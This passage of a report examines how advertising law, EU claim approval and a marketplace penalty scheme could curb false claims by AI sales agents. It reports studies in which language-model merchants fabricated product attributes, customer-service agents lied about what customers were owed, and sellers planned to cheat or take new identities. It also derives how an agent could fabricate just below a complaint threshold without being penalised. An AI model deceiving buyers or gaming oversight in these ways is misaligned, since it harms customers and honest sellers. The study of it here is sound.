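
Under the Lanham Act, a 1946 trademark law, a business can sue a rival whose false advertising is likely to cost it sales, without waiting for the FTC to act. Mathios and Plummer report that within a few weeks of the suit, a court may order the rival to stop the advertising, and that the order usually stays in force during an appeal. Petty observed in *Supplanting Government Regulation with Competitor Lawsuits* that such suits grew as the FTC scaled back its advertising work in the 1980s.

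But a competitor usually has a harder case to prove than the FTC, which can win by showing that the advertiser lacked evidence. The competitor must generally show that the claim is false or misleading. Consumers cannot sue under this law. Courts also require that the claim reached enough of the market to count as advertising or promotion, so a false statement in a single private chat would probably not qualify. The same statement repeated in thousands of chats might, but the competitor would have to find them, perhaps by sending its own buying agent to ask for quotes.

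The advertising industry's tribunal is the National Advertising Division (NAD), now part of BBB National Programs. It asks advertisers for their evidence much as the FTC does, but has no power to compel anyone. Of 1,141 cases reported between 1975 and 1981, it found the claims supported in 583 and unsupported in 435. In the other 123, the advertiser had already dropped the claims. Mathios and Plummer report that when the NAD found a running campaign unsupported, the advertiser changed or withdrew it more than 95% of the time. If a company refuses to cooperate, the NAD may refer the case to the FTC.

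Since 2020 the NAD has offered a fast track for disputes about a single, well-defined issue, with a target of 20 business days for a decision. That is quick by legal standards, but an agent writing 10,000 messages a day would send about 280,000 more in those four weeks. The NAD also works best when a competitor can see the advertisement and complain.

Neither route cost companies as much as an FTC case. Mathios and Plummer found no significant fall in share prices around 32 Lanham Act cases, although the losses when suits began and when they settled were nearly significant. They also found no general fall around the 38 industry cases, though shares did fall for one company that lost on appeal after first winning. Competitors may stop a claim sooner than the FTC, but that will not deter the next claim if the advertiser has already made its profit.

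### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC launched Operation AI Comply, a series of cases against deceptive business practices involving AI. It began with five actions, according to the trade site Everything-PR (2026). The later total depends on what counts as an AI case. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts three cases about AI marketing claims between April 2025 and early 2026.

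One of those three is a clear example of evidence that does not fit the claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text, and that its underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing. Good results on academic writing would not have justified an accuracy claim about all kinds of text.

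Growth Cave, which sold online business opportunities, settled in January 2026 after the FTC accused it of making false claims about its "AI software", among other things. Air AI, which sold software that it said could handle calls in place of human staff, settled in March over FTC allegations that it misled small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the defendants would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

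The most recent of these settlements involves Cox Media Group (CMG) and two smaller marketing firms. They sold "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near phones and other smart devices and target advertisements at the speakers. According to the FTC, the firms falsely claimed that consumers had agreed to this, and the service never listened to conversations. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000. The orders last 20 years, according to a later PPC Land (2026) article, and violating them could bring penalties that a first offence would not.

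As reported, these four cases concerned what companies said about their AI products, not false claims made by an AI agent while selling something. Air AI came close because its product was meant to talk to customers, but the dispute was about how the company had sold that product. Rytr, an earlier case about a tool that could write fake customer reviews, did involve AI-written text, but the FTC set aside its order in that case in December 2025.

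These cases therefore leave open how the FTC would apply the rule to an agent's own sales messages. The 1984 statement is broad enough to include them, since it covers express and implied claims "however conveyed", regardless of who or what wrote them. The FTC has also begun to consider whether a model's output can itself deceive. In a proposed policy statement reported in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, it warned companies that altering outputs to satisfy state AI laws might mislead consumers. The proposal concerns conflicts with state law, though, and does not explain what proof a sales agent needs.

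Fleischaker also reports that the FTC has applied the same standards to claims made to business customers and has charged suppliers that gave other firms deceptive marketing materials. A sales agent's messages to companies would therefore not be exempt, and a developer that ships an agent with ready-made but unproven sales claims could face a similar charge.

### One evidence file and 10,000 pitches

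Suppose a company sells electric heaters through an agent that writes 10,000 tailored pitches a day. The company has paid for one good test. In 40 small flats, over one winter, the heater used 12% less electricity for heating than the heaters it replaced. To adapt the American rule to this agent, the company would need a file containing more than the test report:

- the claim in a form that the test supports, including its limits
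- the full report, with the date, the method and the people who ran the test
- the exact model of heater, the types of home and the older heaters in the comparison
- evidence of what buyers understand the claim to mean, such as a survey
- a date or event that ends the approval, such as a change to the heater's design
- a record of every pitch, linked to the evidence for each factual claim in it

The first five items are close to what a careful advertiser would keep for a television campaign. The last item is new, and without it nobody could tell later which of several million messages the evidence was supposed to support.

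| Pitch | What the buyer would reasonably understand | Does the file cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "In a test in 40 flats, it used 12% less electricity for heating than the old heaters." | The result of the test | Yes |
| "Tests prove that it uses 12% less electricity for heating." | Several tests agree | No, there was only one |
| "You will save 12% on your electricity bill." | The whole bill will fall by 12% | No. If heating makes up half the bill, the saving is 6% |
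| "It should cut your heating costs by 12%", sent to the owner of a large house | The result applies to large houses | No, the test covered only small flats |
| "It gives clean, gentle heat", sent to a parent who has mentioned a child's asthma | The heater is better for the child's breathing | No, this implies a health claim and needs scientific evidence |
| "The cosiest heater you will ever own." | Enthusiasm | It needs no proof, because it is puffery |

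The asthma pitch shows why approving a list of phrases would not be enough. "Clean, gentle heat" might be harmless in a magazine, but an agent can turn it into a health claim by using it in reply to a worried parent. The company would have to judge the pitch together with the conversation that led to it.

Tailoring also increases the evidence a company needs. If the agent adapts its savings figure to five types of home, four climates and three kinds of old heater, it is making 60 separate claims, and one test might support only one of them. The FTC would consider the cost of further tests, but that cost would not justify applying a result from small flats to every home in the country. The company could test more homes, show that a calculation reliably extends the result to them, or have the agent state the limits of the test.

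Rewording creates a further gap, because a simple search for approved figures would find "12% less electricity" but miss a claim that the heater "cuts about an eighth off what you spend keeping warm". The agent could also use vague language that suggests large savings without giving a figure. Some of that language would be legal puffery and some would be an implied claim, and telling them apart would take judgement.

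Inspectors could still find common exaggerations quickly by reading a sample of pitches. Suppose 2% of the pitches, or 200 a day, contain a claim that the file does not support. If inspectors read 300 pitches chosen at random, they would have about a 0.2% chance of finding none of these claims. If 0.1% of pitches, or 10 a day, contain such a claim, the same sample would have about a 26% chance of catching even one. A rare exaggeration could be just as harmful as a common one if it concerned fire safety.

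Standard evidence files might also let the FTC go back to demanding proof from many companies in an industry at once. It abandoned that method, concluding in 1984 that these rounds were expensive and achieved little more than separate investigations. If every heater company kept its evidence and pitches in the same searchable format, software could compare them much more cheaply. Companies would have to pay to keep the files, and the FTC would still need people to judge what disputed claims mean.

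### When the agent ignores the evidence

A company can keep an excellent file while its agent ignores it, just as agents in Vending-Bench Arena contradicted ledgers they had already read. The American rule partly addresses this problem, because the 1984 statement requires a firm to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for its claims. If the agent makes up a promise of a 30% saving, the test report in the example cannot justify it, even if the company had the report all along, because the report is evidence for a different claim.

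Showing reliance is harder with an agent than with a human copywriter. A company might once have produced a lawyer's memo comparing an advertisement's script with the test results. An agent's log could show that it opened the test report before writing a pitch, but the Arena results suggest this is weak evidence of the pitch's accuracy. Comparing the finished pitch with the file would be better, preferably using separate software before the buyer sees the pitch.

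The company could also write the sentences about electricity savings itself and let the agent choose only the greeting, the tone and which approved sentence to use. This would prevent many invented figures, though the agent could still use an approved sentence in a misleading context. It would also limit tailoring, so a buyer with an unusual home might get no useful estimate.

Companies have a reason to accept those limits only if they stand to lose something by ignoring the file. A deployer whose agent regularly makes claims that the deployer's evidence doesn't support breaks the rule, and the FTC could order it to stop. But after *AMG Capital*, a deployer that had kept careful records and told its agent to follow them might well keep the profits from a first offence.

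## European rules that approve health and environmental claims in advance

Under the American rule, sellers judge their own evidence, and the FTC looks at it only if it opens a case. Advance approval is the strictest form of substantiation because the seller may not use a claim until an outside body has examined the evidence and accepted the claim. A 2006 EU regulation requires this for health claims about food. The EU nearly adopted a similar requirement for environmental claims, but the negotiations collapsed in June 2025.

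### How a health claim gets onto the list

A health claim links a food or one of its ingredients to health, as in "Vitamin D contributes to the maintenance of normal bones". The EU regulation on these claims covers labelling, presentation and advertising, according to the environmental law database Ecolex. Sellers may use only claims that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has authorised and listed.

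For ordinary claims about how the body works, national governments collected proposals and sent them to the European Commission with references to the science. A company with a new kind of claim applies individually. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses whether the data establish that the food causes the claimed benefit. The Commission makes the final decision and can refuse a claim that the science supports. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), which contains the first list of permitted claims, explains one such refusal. EFSA had accepted that sodium helps muscles work normally, but the Commission rejected the claim because it would encourage people to eat more salt.

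Each entry on the list gives a wording and the conditions for using it. A porridge maker may say that beta-glucans, a kind of fibre, contribute to normal blood cholesterol levels if each portion contains at least 1 gram of them from oats or barley. The maker must also tell buyers that the benefit requires eating 3 grams a day. Any seller whose food meets the conditions can use the claim without applying for approval.

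### Nearly five years for the first list

The first list took much longer than planned. The figures below come from the 2012 regulation and from EFSA.

| Stage | Number of claims | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National governments submit their lists | More than 44,000 | January 2008 |
| The Commission merges duplicates and sends the rest to EFSA | 4,637 | July 2008 to March 2010 |
| Governments withdraw claims | 331 | Before assessment |
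| The Commission puts plant-based claims on hold | 1,548 | Before the assessments ended |
| EFSA publishes its opinions on the remainder | 2,758 | October 2009 to July 2011 |
| The Commission authorises the first list | 222 | May 2012 |

The law set a deadline of January 2010 for the list of authorised claims, but the ban on rejected claims took effect only in December 2012. One authorised claim can combine many submissions. For example, a claim about sports drinks and water absorption covers 17. The 222 authorised claims therefore do not imply that EFSA rejected 92% of the submissions it assessed.

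HBW Insight's *European Commission Suggests ‘Traditional Use’ Could Resolve Botanicals Deadlock* reports that EFSA assessed some plant-based health claims unfavourably in 2009 because nobody had tested the plants on people. It says around 2,000 claims are awaiting a decision, more than EFSA's earlier count. Sellers may keep using these claims in the meantime, and in 2020 the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006 on nutrition and health claims* described them as unregulated since December 2012. According to *Botanicals and Health claims*, by the pharmacists' association PGEU, a full assessment would reject most of them. The Commission has suggested considering a plant's long history of use as evidence instead of tests on people.

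Some of the claims with the weakest evidence have stayed on the market longest. An agent that learns from sales could make this worse. If "supports your natural defences" sells herbal tea while the claim is on hold, the agent may keep using the phrase even though no assessor has approved it.

The 2020 evaluation concluded that the regulation had not fully achieved its aims for plant-based claims. It also noted that the EU had never set the limits on fat, sugar and salt above which a food may not carry a health claim, although these were due in January 2009. A trade column, Nutraceuticals World's *EU Botanical Health Claims* (2017), cites a study that found the regulation was stifling innovation. That may be true, but even a perfect rule against unproven health claims would discourage some new products, because some would depend on such claims. Judging the harm requires knowing how many of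 the lost products had real benefits.

### The Green Claims Directive

Environmental claims often concern credence attributes, which shoppers cannot verify themselves, such as how much carbon a factory emitted. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, cites European Commission findings that three in four products on the EU market carry a green claim and that more than half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded.

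In March 2023 the European Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive. Under the proposal, a company would have to base each explicit environmental claim on recognised science and state whether it applied to the whole product or only part of it. An accredited independent body would check the claim before the company used it. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the amount of evidence required would depend on the type of claim, and not every claim would need a study of the product's whole life cycle.

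Businesses still objected to the cost. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), complained that some claims would have needed a full life-cycle study and that verifiers would have added fees and waiting times. It predicted that companies would drop environmental claims or withdraw products from sale. The Council, which represents national governments, had tried to reduce the burden by exempting simpler claims from outside verification.

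The final dispute was about very small firms. Pioneers Post's *EU anti-greenwashing law torpedoed after Commission’s shock U-turn* (2025) reports that in June 2025 three conservative and far-right groups in the Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the proposal. Three days before the last round of talks, the Commission announced that it intended to do so. *On hold EU pulls the plug on Green Claims Directive*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the Commission later explained it would withdraw the proposal unless the Council dropped an amendment covering 30 million micro-enterprises. Italy then withdrew its support, which left the proposal without a majority among governments.

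On 4 November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed withdrawing initiatives that had failed to win enough support. The Green Claims Directive is one of them, according to WKÖ, which welcomed the decision, and the campaign group Positive Money (*What's in the European Commission's 2027 work programme?*, 2026), which criticised it.

AI sales agents would make the argument about exempting small firms harder to settle. Exempting a business with few employees makes sense when people write its claims, because they will not write many. But a one-person shop with an agent could make as many claims as a supermarket chain. A future law might therefore base its threshold on the number of claims or customers instead of staff.

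A companion law survived, and since 27 September 2026 it has banned generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company has evidence for them. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies now lack a clear way to prove their claims are true.

### Demanding proof afterwards

Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading consumers, lets a seller make a factual claim without prior approval. National authorities and courts can then demand evidence that the claim is accurate, and can treat it as inaccurate if the seller has too little evidence or none. Because Article 12 concerns accuracy, a seller could presumably rely on a test it ran after making the claim. In the United States, that test would come too late to make the original claim lawful.

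Checking claims only after they are published spares companies a wait for approval, but misleading claims can stay in use for years. In November 2023 the consumer federation BEUC (2026) complained about recycling claims on bottled water from Coca-Cola, Nestlé and Danone. Danone was the last of the three to agree to change its labels, in October 2026. One disputed claim was "I am a bottle made from 100% recycled plastic". The new wording adds that this excludes the cap and label, according to The Brussels Times' *Major brands forced to clarify plastic bottle recycling claims after EU intervention* (2026). A verifier under the Green Claims Directive would probably have caught the problem before the labels were printed, because the companies would have had to show which parts of the bottle the claim covered.

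### One day of sales against three years of assessments

EFSA assessed 2,758 claims between July 2008, when it received the first batch, and July 2011, when it published its last opinions on them. That is about 920 claims a year. If an AI sales agent wrote 10,000 pitches a day, each with one factual claim, EFSA would need almost 11 years at that pace to assess one day's pitches.

That comparison exaggerates the problem because many of the pitches would repeat each other. The Commission merged the 44,000 national submissions into 4,637, about a tenth as many. If the agent's pitches overlapped as much, a day's output would contain about 1,050 distinct claims, still more than a year's work for EFSA. The backlog would grow more slowly after that because most of the next day's claims would already be on file.

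In the long run, whether advance approval can keep up depends on how many new claims each agent makes a day. At EFSA's pace of about 2.5 claims a day, a single agent making three new claims a day would take up all of its capacity. A body that worked ten times as fast could handle 25 a day from all the agents in the market combined. AI could help assessors read the evidence faster, but it could not supply the human studies whose absence stalled the plant-based claims.

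### Holding an agent to a fixed list

However, one approval can cover any number of an agent's conversations. EFSA assessed the beta-glucan claim once, and every porridge seller in the EU can repeat it. A deployer could restrict its agent to claims on the list, and software would apply that restriction to every message, whereas a human sales assistant might forget it.

Software can easily apply some of the conditions. For example, it can read a recipe, confirm that a portion contains 1 gram of beta-glucans, and add the required sentence about eating 3 grams a day. The Commission keeps a public register of authorised and rejected claims, with the reasons for each rejection. A buying agent could check that register instead of trusting the seller. An inspector could show that an unlisted health claim broke the rules without having to judge a scientific study, which could shorten the detection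 lag.

The rules are harder to apply when the agent rephrases an approved claim. The 2012 regulation applies the same conditions to any wording that means the same thing to consumers, so somebody has to decide whether the new wording does. "Helps keep your cholesterol normal" is close to the approved beta-glucan claim, but "will bring your cholesterol down" promises a change rather than maintenance. Context also matters, as it did with the heater pitch to the worried parent. A shopper who has just mentioned a diagnosis of high cholesterol could take even the exact approved sentence as a recommendation for treatment.

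Copying approved sentences word for word would avoid the rephrasing problem, but the deployer would also need to restrict when the agent may use them. For example, the deployer might stop the agent from making any health claim once a customer mentions an illness, and have it suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist instead. The agent would sell less porridge to those customers but would avoid some of its most dangerous claims.

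### What a list leaves out

A list of approved health claims works because the relationship between oat fibre and cholesterol does not change from one customer to the next. But much of what an agent says concerns a particular customer, order or moment. A shopper may ask whether a heater will fit behind the sofa, or whether a cereal comes from a factory that handles nuts. If no approved sentence covers the question, the agent must either decline to answer or improvise. Declining could deprive the shopper of useful or even important information.

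A list of general claims cannot include claims about past events, because no assessor could decide in advance whether "we sent your refund on Tuesday" will be true. A list of approved product claims would have prevented none of the false payment and delivery claims in Vending-Bench Arena unless it had also stopped the agents from discussing anything else.

A regulator or deployer could partly solve this by approving sentence templates. One might be "We sent your refund of [amount] on [date]", and software would fill the blanks from the payment records. If the records contained no refund, the agent could not send the sentence. A shop might need only a few dozen templates, few enough to review. But each template would need a reliable record behind it, and other software would have to catch the agent if it made the same claim in its own words.

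Negotiation is harder to fit into this system. An agent that tells a supplier "your competitor offered me $1.00" could attach the competitor's quote, if it has one and may share it. But "I can't pay more than $1.20" describes a limit that the deployer sets and can change at any time. A rule could require that limit to be real, and software could check it against the deployer's instructions. The deployer could still set a limit of $1.20, wait for the supplier to refuse, and raise it a minute later. Banning such statements would prevent this, but it would put the agent at a disadvantage against human negotiators, who could still bluff.

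## An online marketplace that penalises AI merchants on buyers' complaints

An online marketplace can rarely demand evidence for every claim, as an assessor of health claims can, because it hosts too many products and often only the seller knows the facts about them. It receives complaints, but some come from buyers who are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for AI merchants that relies only on those complaints, and tested it in a simulated market.

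The goods came from real catalogues containing 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant was a language model acting for one brand. It saw some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' current listings, then wrote its own listing. Yang and colleagues counted an added attribute as a fabrication if the product's full record did not support it. A correct guess therefore did not count, although it would break the American substantiation rule.

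### Honesty instructions under competition

The merchants were told to list an attribute only if the product had it. Under competitive pressure, they still fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model and the type of pressure.

Yang and colleagues then compared six wordings of the honesty instruction: the original, a polite request, a strict ban, an appeal to ethics, a checklist, and a warning that misled buyers would complain and the merchant's reputation would fall. When merchants were also told to beat their rivals' listings, fabrication ranged from 43% to 93%, compared with 82% to 99% with no honesty instruction. Only the warning made a large difference, and only for two of the four models. Fabrication dropped to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3.

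The competitive prompts were unusually forceful. One gave merchants the sole objective of beating competitors on attractiveness. Another included the line "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take as permission to disregard the honesty instruction. The experiment therefore shows that an honesty instruction may not outweigh a strong push in the same prompt, but it doesn't show that such instructions never work. Instructions can have a large effect in other settings. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) found that, in a simulated office, a strong confidentiality instruction reduced from 71% to 1% the share of agents that revealed a private preference of the employee they represented.

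All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones vary widely in how often they lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents that had a business reason to deny customers what they were owed. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew the right answer, so its false denials were lies. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in just over half of the cases.

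In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) dropped the forceful prompts and asked five current models to describe real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, with the sole aim of getting buyers to select the tools more often. All five models ended up overstating what their tools could do. For the Amazon tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions ended up with an average of 4.7 claims that the tool's own sample output contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. A marketplace might therefore prevent more fabrication by screening the models that write listings than by rewording their instructions.

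### How AI buyers respond to invented features

Yang and colleagues also showed four language models two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. If the padding had made no difference, the models would have chosen each listing about half the time. Three of them chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time. The fourth, Gemma 3, chose it 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature, and at least 90% of the time when it contained several.

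The buyers could not look anything up, and they were instructed to find the best value based on the listed attributes and the price. On that information, a listing with more features was the sensible choice. Buying agents can be warier when they can question the seller. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), newer models haggled over groceries, and buyers who did not know the seller's lowest price were only mildly credulous.

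A choice rate near 100% also doesn't measure how much a claim is worth to the seller. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added a single unverified sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until AI shoppers chose it only half the time. Among sentences that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, the value measured this way ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. These values give a rough idea of g, the seller's gain from each false claim in the condition for when deception stops being profitable.

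Fabrication can eventually make listings useless. In the Amazon market that Tang and colleagues built, the sellers using Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and began choosing by position in the list. The share of questions buyers could answer with the chosen tool fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random.

### The penalty formula

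In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Suppose a merchant has 1,000 buyers and misleads 100 of them. If 80% of the misled buyers complain, the marketplace receives 80 justified complaints and 45 mistaken ones. It sees only the total of 125, a complaint rate of 12.5%. An honest merchant with 1,000 buyers would still receive about 50 complaints.

The marketplace then lowers the merchant's reputation by

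**P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)**

- D is the complaint rate, here 0.125.
- τ is the allowance for mistaken complaints. In the experiments it was about 0.075, half as high again as the rate an honest merchant would expect.
- max(0, D − τ) is the excess over the allowance, or zero if there is none. Here it is 0.05, while an honest merchant with a complaint rate of 5% has no excess and loses nothing.
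- r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as a rating out of five stars.
- λ sets how much more heavily the penalty falls on trusted merchants. With the value of 3.6 that Yang and colleagues used, a five-star merchant loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a zero-star merchant with the same excess.
- c sets the overall severity.

Reputation recovers gradually between penalties, and a merchant with a lower reputation sells less.

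Trusted merchants face a heavier penalty per complaint to compensate for buyers' lower vigilance. If buyers check a five-star seller's claims less carefully, the same amount of fabrication produces fewer complaints. The marketplace never learns which buyers a merchant misled, so it cannot measure this effect from complaints, and Yang and colleagues had to assume its size. In the customer-service tests, simulated customers detected 72% of lies when they began with little trust in the agent and 32% when they began with a lot. That ratio would justify a penalty 2.25 times as heavy for the most trusted sellers, about half of what Yang and colleagues used. Even this is weak support, because the researchers designed those customers to check less when they trusted the agent.

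The allowance for mistaken complaints is also hard to set. The marketplace estimates their normal rate by looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that honest sellers are the largest group. If most merchants are AI agents that fabricate as often as these did, there may be too few honest sellers to make that estimate.

### What happened to honest sellers

| Penalty | Share of sales that honest sellers kept |
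|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The formula above | 100% |
| Three established methods of scoring complaints | 96% |
| A flat penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| The formula without its allowance | 89% |

The allowance protects honest sellers, who lose 11% of their sales when it is removed from the formula. When Yang and colleagues combined the harm to misled buyers with the harm to honest sellers, their formula gave the best overall result with all four models.

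The protection could be weaker for small shops. An honest merchant with 20 buyers exceeds the 7.5% allowance as soon as two of them complain by mistake. If 5% of buyers complain by mistake on average, that would happen in about 26% of rounds. A marketplace could wait for more sales before imposing a penalty, but a dishonest newcomer would then have longer to sell. The simulated buyers complain only when they are misled or mistaken, whereas a real competitor could have an AI agent file hundreds of false complaints. Under the formula, the penalty would be largest for a victim with a five-star rating.

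### When a penalty does not change the merchant's claims

The penalty on its own barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues established this by comparing four groups:

| Group | Penalty | Message to the merchant | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Starting point |
| B | No | A general reminder to review its listing | Almost none |
| C | Yes | The same general reminder | Almost none |
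| D | Yes | A note about its lost reputation and sales | A large fall |

The merchants in group D received the note only after their reputation had fallen. Groups B and C received their reminders at matching times, so timing cannot explain the difference between the groups. In one version, the note disappeared once reputation recovered, and the merchants soon began fabricating again. In another, the note stayed for the rest of the run, and fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in group B for the two models that fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

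Deterrence normally assumes that whoever chooses the claims will weigh the penalty against the gain. The merchants in group C had the information to do so, since their prompt said that sales depended on reputation and they saw their star rating every round. But they kept fabricating, presumably because they did not connect the lost stars with particular claims. Even when the prompt stated in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales, merchants often mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of what they added was still fabricated.

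A human deployer might make the connection and reconfigure the agent. The simulation has no deployer, so the note partly stands in for one. But a deployer with thousands of listings might notice only that sales were down and tell the agent to make the listings more attractive. It would help if, before the agent wrote its next listing, the marketplace told it which claim buyers had complained about.

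Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, in which the merchants stop fabricating because it loses them sales. But the merchants may simply have obeyed the note, which said that whatever they had changed in their last listing "is hurting you" and included an instruction to reverse that change. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues would have needed to send the same note to merchants that had lost nothing. If the merchants were only obeying, their honesty would last only as long as the deployer kept using the note.

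The penalty can still protect buyers when it fails to change a merchant's conduct, because a merchant with a poor reputation reaches fewer of them. This happens automatically in the simulation, and a real marketplace could do something similar by moving low-rated sellers down its search results.

### How much a calculating liar can hide

A merchant that understood the formula could fabricate just enough to stay within the allowance. Let f be the share of buyers it misleads, p_det the chance that a misled buyer complains, p_false the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, and m the margin that the marketplace adds to p_false to set its allowance. The merchant avoids any penalty as long as

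f × p_det + (1 − f) × p_false ≤ (1 + m) × p_false

Solving for f gives the most it can get away with:

**f\* = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false)**

If satisfied buyers complain 5% of the time and the margin is 50%, the result depends on how often misled buyers complain.

| Misled buyers who complain | Share of buyers the merchant can mislead without penalty |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
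| 7.5% | 100% |

The scheme works well in the first row but fails in the last, where even a merchant that misleads every buyer stays within the allowance. Reducing the margin would help a little, but it would also penalise more honest merchants for mistaken complaints. When misled buyers complain no more often than satisfied ones, no margin can distinguish honest merchants from dishonest ones.

The models in the study were poor at this kind of calculation. When Yang and colleagues told them about the allowance and instructed them to stay just below it, they fabricated 47% to 77% of the attributes they added and lost their reputations. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, far more than the 2.3% that a perfect calculator could have misled without penalty. More capable models may come closer to the perfect strategy, which does less harm but never triggers a penalty.

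Merchants can also escape penalties by giving up their reputation. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), deceptive sellers abandon a damaged identity and open a new one. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), every AI seller in a ratings-only market planned to cheat just before the market closed.

Whether misled buyers complain depends mostly on what the false claim is about. Yang and colleagues describe all the attributes in their market as credence attributes, including "fully waterproof" and "organic". But a coat that leaks will draw complaints, while buyers of ordinary cotton labelled as organic may never find out, so a merchant could make the organic claim to every buyer without an extra complaint. The penalty would therefore give merchants a reason to move from claims like "waterproof" to claims like "organic". The simulation could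 not show whether they would do so, because it gives all fabrications by the same merchant an equal chance of causing complaints.

### Ski resorts and skiers with phones

Yang and colleagues have not yet tried their scheme in a real marketplace, but field evidence exists on human sellers whose customers could easily see the truth. Ski resorts publish daily figures for fresh snow, which skiers use to decide where to go. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, compared these figures with government data for four seasons between 2004 and 2008 and found that the resorts reported 12% to 23% more snow.

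Some of that gap could be real, since resorts are built on snowy mountains, so Zinman and Zitzewitz also compared weekends with weekdays. Resorts reported about 22% more fresh snow at weekends, when more people are free to choose where to ski, while the government data showed no clear weekend difference. Many resorts reported accurately, but perhaps 10% to 15% exaggerated by at least half an inch at weekends.

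Resorts with a money-back guarantee exaggerated less. A typical guarantee refunded the day's ticket if the skier took no more than one run, so a false snow report could cost the resort money that same morning. The statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak, though, and honest resorts may simply be more willing to offer refunds.

Ski resorts had been exaggerating their snowfall even though skiers discover a false report as soon as they arrive, and many could decide never to return. On 8 January 2009, SkiReport.com added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post their own reports from the slopes, directly below the resort's figure. In March, one skier wrote that Jackson Hole had not received 15 inches that day but "more like 0".

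In a working-paper version of *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (2012), Zinman and Zitzewitz reported that resorts with good iPhone reception essentially stopped exaggerating at weekends after the launch. Their weekend figures fell by about a quarter of an inch relative to those of other resorts. In the published version, Zinman and Zitzewitz call the evidence "merely suggestive", because the two groups of resorts may differ in other ways and slopeside webcams could also have contributed.

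The resorts may have had little to lose by no longer exaggerating weekend snowfall. The working paper also shows that visits to resort websites rose with reported snow on weekdays but not at weekends, which suggests that skiers had learned to discount the weekend figures. The AI buyers that preferred padded listings had no past purchases to learn from. A buying agent that kept a record of how often a seller's claims had proved false could discount them as the skiers did.

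Unlike a star rating, the skiers' reports described exactly what was wrong and reached other skiers before they bought a ticket. They would also work against an agent that tells each customer something different, because a skier who reads that the slopes are bare can reject any figure the agent offers.

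## Restaurant hygiene grades and sponsored-post labels

The skiers who reported bare slopes did so voluntarily, whereas a disclosure rule requires someone to publish the information. The rule's effect depends heavily on who that is. In Los Angeles, county inspectors grade restaurants, and the restaurants must display their grades. On social media, influencers (people whom brands pay to promote products to their followers) must label their own advertisements.

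### How a Los Angeles restaurant gets its grade

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's governing board voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors were already visiting each restaurant about twice a year at random times, but until then restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

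Each inspection starts at 100 points, and the inspector deducts a fixed number for each violation. In 1998, food at the wrong temperature lost a restaurant five points, signs of cockroaches three, and a working but dirty toilet two. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The card showed the numerical score instead of a letter if it was below 70. Owners who thought they could quickly fix a problem could pay $161 for another inspection, but only once a year.

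In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie examined inspection and tax records for 13,544 of these restaurants. Where restaurants had to display their grade cards, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell by about 1% at C-grade restaurants.

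Higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. After the cards appeared, a large cluster of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Their main evidence of real improvement came from hospitals, where they estimated that compulsory grades had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 other places have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the hospital result, the pair's most influential finding, in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified.

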